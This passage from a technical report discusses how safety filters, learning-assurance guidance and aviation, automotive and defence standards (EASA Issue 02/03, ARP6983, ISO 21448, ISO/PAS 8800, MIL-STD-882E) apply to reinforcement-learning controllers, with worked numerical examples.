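The method assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. This assumption does not fit a sharply turning aircraft well. The study tests the method only in simulation.

Limits on the probability of a violation can also require wide margins. By one lemma in the paper, a margin of √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations keeps that probability at or below ε. For a 1 per cent risk, the margin is almost ten standard deviations, whereas a single limit with normally distributed noise needs only about 2.3. If the noise in a vehicle's position had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the margins would be about 5 metres and 1.2 metres respectively.

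### Finding the safe set

For the vehicle and the wall, one line of algebra gives the safe set. Finding the safe set for two aircraft is much harder. Even if they stay at the same altitude, it takes eight numbers to describe their positions and velocities. Hobbs and colleagues say that methods for calculating safe sets generally do not scale to complex systems with many variables, and may find a set much smaller than the true one. The filter would then block many safe actions.

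Instead of calculating the whole set, engineers usually choose a small set of states they know to be safe, such as circling well away from other traffic. At each step, the filter simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state. If the simulated aircraft reaches the circle without breaking a rule, the filter can safely allow the action. The F-16 system similarly simulates its pull-up and compares the path with a map of the terrain.

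Simulation moves some of the difficulty into flight, where computing time is limited. A longer manoeuvre takes more computation and gives small errors in the starting state or the model more time to grow. The simulation also checks the path only at separate moments. If two aircraft approach each other at 300 metres per second and the filter checks every 0.1 seconds, they move 30 metres closer between checks. That equals the minimum separation in the example above, so the filter needs shorter intervals or an extra margin.

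### Training with and without the filter

Adding a filter changes which states a policy encounters. If a policy trained without the filter steers across behind the lead and the filter repeatedly turns the aircraft away, the aircraft may spend time in positions that the policy never reached in training. The conflict between policy and filter can also leave a vehicle stuck. For example, a corridor robot whose policy keeps driving it forward while its filter keeps it away from a pallet may stand there until someone moves the pallet. Esmaeili and colleagues warn of such unwanted resting points and of poor performance when a filter intervenes often.

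Training with the filter running exposes the policy to these corrections, but it can also hide the policy's mistakes. If the filter prevents every collision and the reward includes no penalty for its interventions, training does little to teach the policy to keep its distance. The policy may then be more dangerous than one trained without the filter if the filter fails or someone turns it off. Penalising each intervention would reduce this problem, though too large a penalty could train the wingman to stay far from the lead and never join the formation.

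The filter guarantees the distance and geofence rules for any policy, as long as its model and state data are sound, so a mismatch in training affects performance but not compliance with those rules. The guarantee does not cover jet wash or losing sight of the lead, where safety still depends on what the policy learned and on the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues planned to test policies trained both ways, after testing the filter with a scripted controller in place of the network. A fair comparison would record how often the filter intervened, how often each policy broke the soft constraints, and how often the wingman reached its position.

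## What aviation, automotive and defence standards ask for

A developer needs someone to accept a proof, test campaign or safety filter as evidence, and in civil aviation that is a certification authority. The usual software standards rely on development assurance, in which engineers write requirements, trace every line of code to one of them, and review and test the result. They do more of this work for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. But engineers cannot trace a parameter in a policy network to a requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of standards such as DO-178, which covers aircraft software, to the shift from requirements to data.

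### Learning assurance in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first machine learning guidance in 2021 and a second version, Issue 02 of its concept paper, in March 2024. Issue 02 adds "learning assurance" to development assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the learned component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. A component generalises if it performs adequately on operational data that was not used in training, and it is robust if it continues to perform adequately in all foreseeable conditions.

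Developers describe the operating envelope at two levels, with an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the learned component. For the corridor robot, the operational domain might include wet floors and loads of up to 40 kilograms. The operational design domain would describe how these conditions affect the policy, such as longer stopping distances that cannot be explained by its inputs.

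The data or scenarios used in development must be correct, complete and representative of this envelope. Learning then follows a W-shaped process, in which the developers verify the trained model, convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware, and verify it again because the conversion can change its outputs.

The system must also record data in service for safety monitoring and accident investigation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour. For a learned controller, the recording would need to include the estimated state, the chosen action and the action the machine carried out, because investigators could not otherwise tell a bad decision from a slow actuator.

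One objective in Issue 02 concerns generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can be in service than in its tests. A simple bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, applies to a finished model tested on n independent examples that played no part in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|measured error rate − true error rate| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two rates differ by at most 1.4 percentage points. Reducing this bound to 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million examples.

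The bound assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as those in service. For a frozen policy, each example must therefore be a whole mission, with conditions that the developers draw at random from the operating envelope. The bound then covers untrained states in proportion to how often such missions reach them. It gives no assurance about any particular untrained state, so the applicant also needs targeted tests or a proof for dangerous untrained states.

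The applicant must work out much of the method. EASA acknowledges that it does not yet have ways to show compliance with some of its more challenging objectives at the highest levels of criticality. A developer would have to decide how to measure coverage of the envelope, how large a sensor error the policy must tolerate, and how often a randomised policy may choose a bad action.

### How dangerous a learned component may be

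Because of these gaps, EASA limits where it will accept machine learning at first. Aircraft components have development assurance levels from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. Under Issue 02, components trained by supervised learning cannot be at level A or B. Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, is restricted to level D.

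Even level C is demanding. On a large aeroplane, a system failure of the corresponding severity should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without such a failure.

Engineers can normally give a component a lower level if an independent component protects against its failures. Issue 02 does not allow such reductions for items inside an AI component. On a plain reading, a developer could not lower a policy from level B to level C by adding a safety filter that meets the stricter requirements, however well the filter worked. EASA plans to revisit this restriction once it has more experience with machine learning.

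### Whether the aviation documents cover reinforcement learning

EASA's draft guidance includes reinforcement learning, but its proposed rules do not. Issue 02 of the guidance defines reinforcement learning and leaves guidance on it to a later issue.

| Document | Status on official pages | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024, not binding | Left to a later issue |
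| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft published on 3 June 2026 | Added |
| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025, still a proposal | To be added later |
| ARP6983/ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft, listed as under development in June 2026 | Left to Issue 2 |

EASA (2026) invited comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August and said that a consolidation phase would follow. In September, the agency still called the document a proposed issue. Developers can therefore use it to prepare but cannot yet treat its requirements as settled.

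Proposed Issue 03 also adds EASA's Level 3 systems, which is important for learned controllers. At Level 1, a person makes every decision with the system's help. At Level 2, the system may act, but a person oversees it fully and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all. The formation-flying aircraft, with its safety pilot on board, would probably be Level 2, while a delivery drone flying alone through a forest would be Level 3.

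EASA wrote the rule proposal, a separate document, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later.

Approval may be possible before general rules exist. EASA says it may apply the material in Issue 02 to individual certification projects, for instance through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how a project will handle an unusual issue. If EASA treats the later guidance the same way, the developer of a learned controller could agree project-specific terms with the agency. The developer would have to propose most of the evidence, with no established practice to follow.

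### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

EASA's guidance sets objectives, and industry standards usually explain how to meet them. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write such a standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from that August, describes the seventh draft. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development that month.

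The first issue of EUROCAE's standard covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, at level C or below for aircraft, although its title refers to aeronautical products "implementing AI". Developers must first carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above that level. For air traffic management software, the draft allows one level that EASA's Issue 02 excludes. Unless one of the documents changes, an applicant could follow the standard and still exceed EASA's limit.

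The restriction to supervised learning may also fail to exclude policies that came from reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks learned to reproduce a table of action values, so their training method would fall within the standard. A developer could train a policy by reinforcement learning, record its actions in many states, and train a second network to copy them. The second network's training method would also fall within the standard, but evidence that it copied the policy accurately would not show that the policy was safe, so an assessor would need to examine where the labels came from.

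The committee takes a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on meeting performance thresholds with an acceptable rate of error. The choice of measure matters for a controller because some harmful episodes could count as successes. The robot arm that Haider and colleagues tested sometimes dropped the heavy box and still reached its target, so it would have met a threshold based only on reaching the target. Under this approach, useful evidence about untrained states would be the rate of hazardous outcomes on missions that include such states. The applicant would have to choose those missions, justify the acceptable rate, and explain why the standard should apply to reinforcement learning at all.

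### Known and unknown road scenarios

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, because the vehicle's design cannot cope with a situation or because someone misuses the vehicle in a foreseeable way. It calls this subject the safety of the intended functionality. A typical case is a policy that drives into a forklift because it trained only with pedestrians.

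ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Area 1: the team has evidence that the vehicle copes | Area 4: the vehicle would cope, but nobody has checked |
| **Unsafe** | Area 2: the team knows that the vehicle can cause harm | Area 3: the vehicle can cause harm, but nobody knows |

The team looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, that could turn a weakness in the design into dangerous behaviour. It reduces Area 2 by improving the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive. It reduces Area 3 by searching for dangerous scenarios, which then move into Area 2. Before release, the team must argue that the remaining risk from both areas is acceptable. It keeps looking for new hazards once the vehicles are on the road.

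This scheme suits a learned policy in one respect, because a scenario is a sequence of events rather than a single state. For example, the delivery vehicle's near-obstacle starts were in Area 3 until the verification team tested them and moved them to Area 2. Retraining might make those starts safe but make some Area 1 scenarios dangerous, so the team would have to check Area 1 again afterwards.

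"Unknown" in ISO 21448 refers to what the engineers do not know, regardless of what the policy has experienced in training. The ACAS Xu networks trained on states from across their whole input range, yet their near collisions remained unknown until somebody searched for them. Engineers may also know from tests that a robot brakes safely for a forklift, even if it never encountered one in training. A count of untrained states is therefore a poor measure of Area 3.

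Engineers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that the next observation will be a kind of scenario they have not yet seen. The method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If each drive contains one scenario, and 20 kinds appeared only once in 10,000 randomly chosen drives, the chance that the next drive brings a new kind is about 20/10,000, or one in 500. A fleet making 1,000 drives a day would then meet about two new kinds a day. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide scenarios into kinds, and it does not show how many new kinds would be dangerous.

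Uncertain actions do not fit easily into the four areas of ISO 21448. If a randomised policy avoids a collision in 98 of 100 repetitions of one scenario, that scenario is neither simply safe nor simply unsafe. The team has to measure the probability of harm and compare it with an acceptance limit. The standard leaves the manufacturer to set and justify such limits, so two manufacturers with the same test results could reach different conclusions.

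### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both road-vehicle standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement to publish than a full international standard. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, safety analysis, testing, measures during operation and the argument that connects the evidence. It also treats datasets much like physical parts, which engineers specify, design, check and maintain.

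This works well for a pedestrian detector, because engineers can use the same test images for every detector they train. But a policy, such as the delivery vehicle's, generates its own data by acting. If training makes a car drive closer to the kerb, the car will encounter different states.

An accurate result on a fixed test set can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a driving policy chooses the wrong action in 0.1 per cent of recorded states. On the road, its first wrong action takes the car partly out of its lane, where there are no recordings, and every later action is wrong too. Over 500 decisions, an average of about 21 per cent would be wrong. Conversely, a policy that corrects its mistakes quickly may often disagree with the recorded driver and still drive safely.

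Engineers could check the training data for completeness and still learn little about the finished policy, because many algorithms store experience from earlier versions of the policy. The data may contain thousands of crashes from the first hours of training but few of the states that the finished policy visits.

Imrie and colleagues responded to the same mismatch in AMLAS by replacing dataset requirements with plans for the simulator, exploration and testing. A manufacturer using ISO/PAS 8800 could do something similar. Its main evidence about states the policy was not trained on would be closed-loop tests of the final policy, in which each action affects the next observation. The tests would start from states chosen across the operating envelope. To address uncertain actions, the manufacturer would repeat each scenario with different random disturbances and report how often the policy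 caused a hazard. A monitor could add evidence if tests showed that its alarms came early enough. The manufacturer would still have to show that the simulator was accurate and the starting states were adequate.

### Level of rigour in defence

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard, assesses software by the severity of the possible harm and the amount of control the software has over the hardware. It uses these instead of a failure probability because it is difficult to estimate how likely software is to fail. Severity and control together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines the level of rigour, or how much analysis and testing the developers must do.

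| Criticality index | Level of rigour |
|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing |
| 2 | The same, without analysis of the code |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture, and carry out in-depth safety testing |
| 4 | Carry out safety testing |
| 5 | No safety-specific work |

Software that could kill someone has an index of 1 if nothing can intervene in time. Adding an independent mechanism that has time to intervene does not change this. The index becomes 2 only if another component or person has to complete the software's commands and every defined hazard has redundant, independent safeguards. The filter on the formation-flying aircraft would not be enough on its own to make the index 2, because it addresses the network's part in only two of the six hazards.

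The highest level of rigour also loses much of its value when the software is a policy network. The code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a reviewer could find no fault in it because any dangerous behaviour comes from the parameters, which code analysis was not designed to examine. Under the standard, if the developers don't complete the required work, someone in authority must accept the resulting risk. A programme can therefore be left with a formal risk because a required task doesn't suit a policy network, even when the policy performs well.

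Doctoral research completed at Washington University in St. Louis in 2023 extends level of rigour to reinforcement learning by treating known and unknown hazards differently. A hazard analysis identifies the known hazards, and a deterministic analysis addresses the unsafe scenarios they produce. For the corridor robot, engineers might calculate the longest stopping distance on a wet floor with the heaviest permitted load, and use it to set the robot's speed limit. For unsafe scenarios that nobody has identified, the method relies on a rigorous development process intended to produce a robust, accurate and generalisable model. The added activities are meant to supplement the usual ones for software.

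Analysing a known hazard can show that a particular accident will not happen, if the analysis makes correct assumptions about the brakes and sensors. A disciplined development process provides only indirect evidence about how an agent will behave in a state it was not trained on. Reviewing the reward function, recording which states the agent explored and testing the policy independently should all remove some errors. But a team could complete every activity and still produce a robot that drives into a forklift, and the completed checklist would not show how likely this was.

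Researchers could test whether more rigour makes learned policies safer by having several teams train policies for the same task at different levels of rigour, then running all the policies through the same large set of hidden scenarios. If the more rigorous teams' policies caused fewer hazards in scenarios that no team had considered, that would support using the rigour of the development process as evidence about unknown hazards. Without this comparison, the applicant has to justify why a given level of rigour is enough, and would do better to present evidence of that rigour alongside measured failure rates than in place of them.
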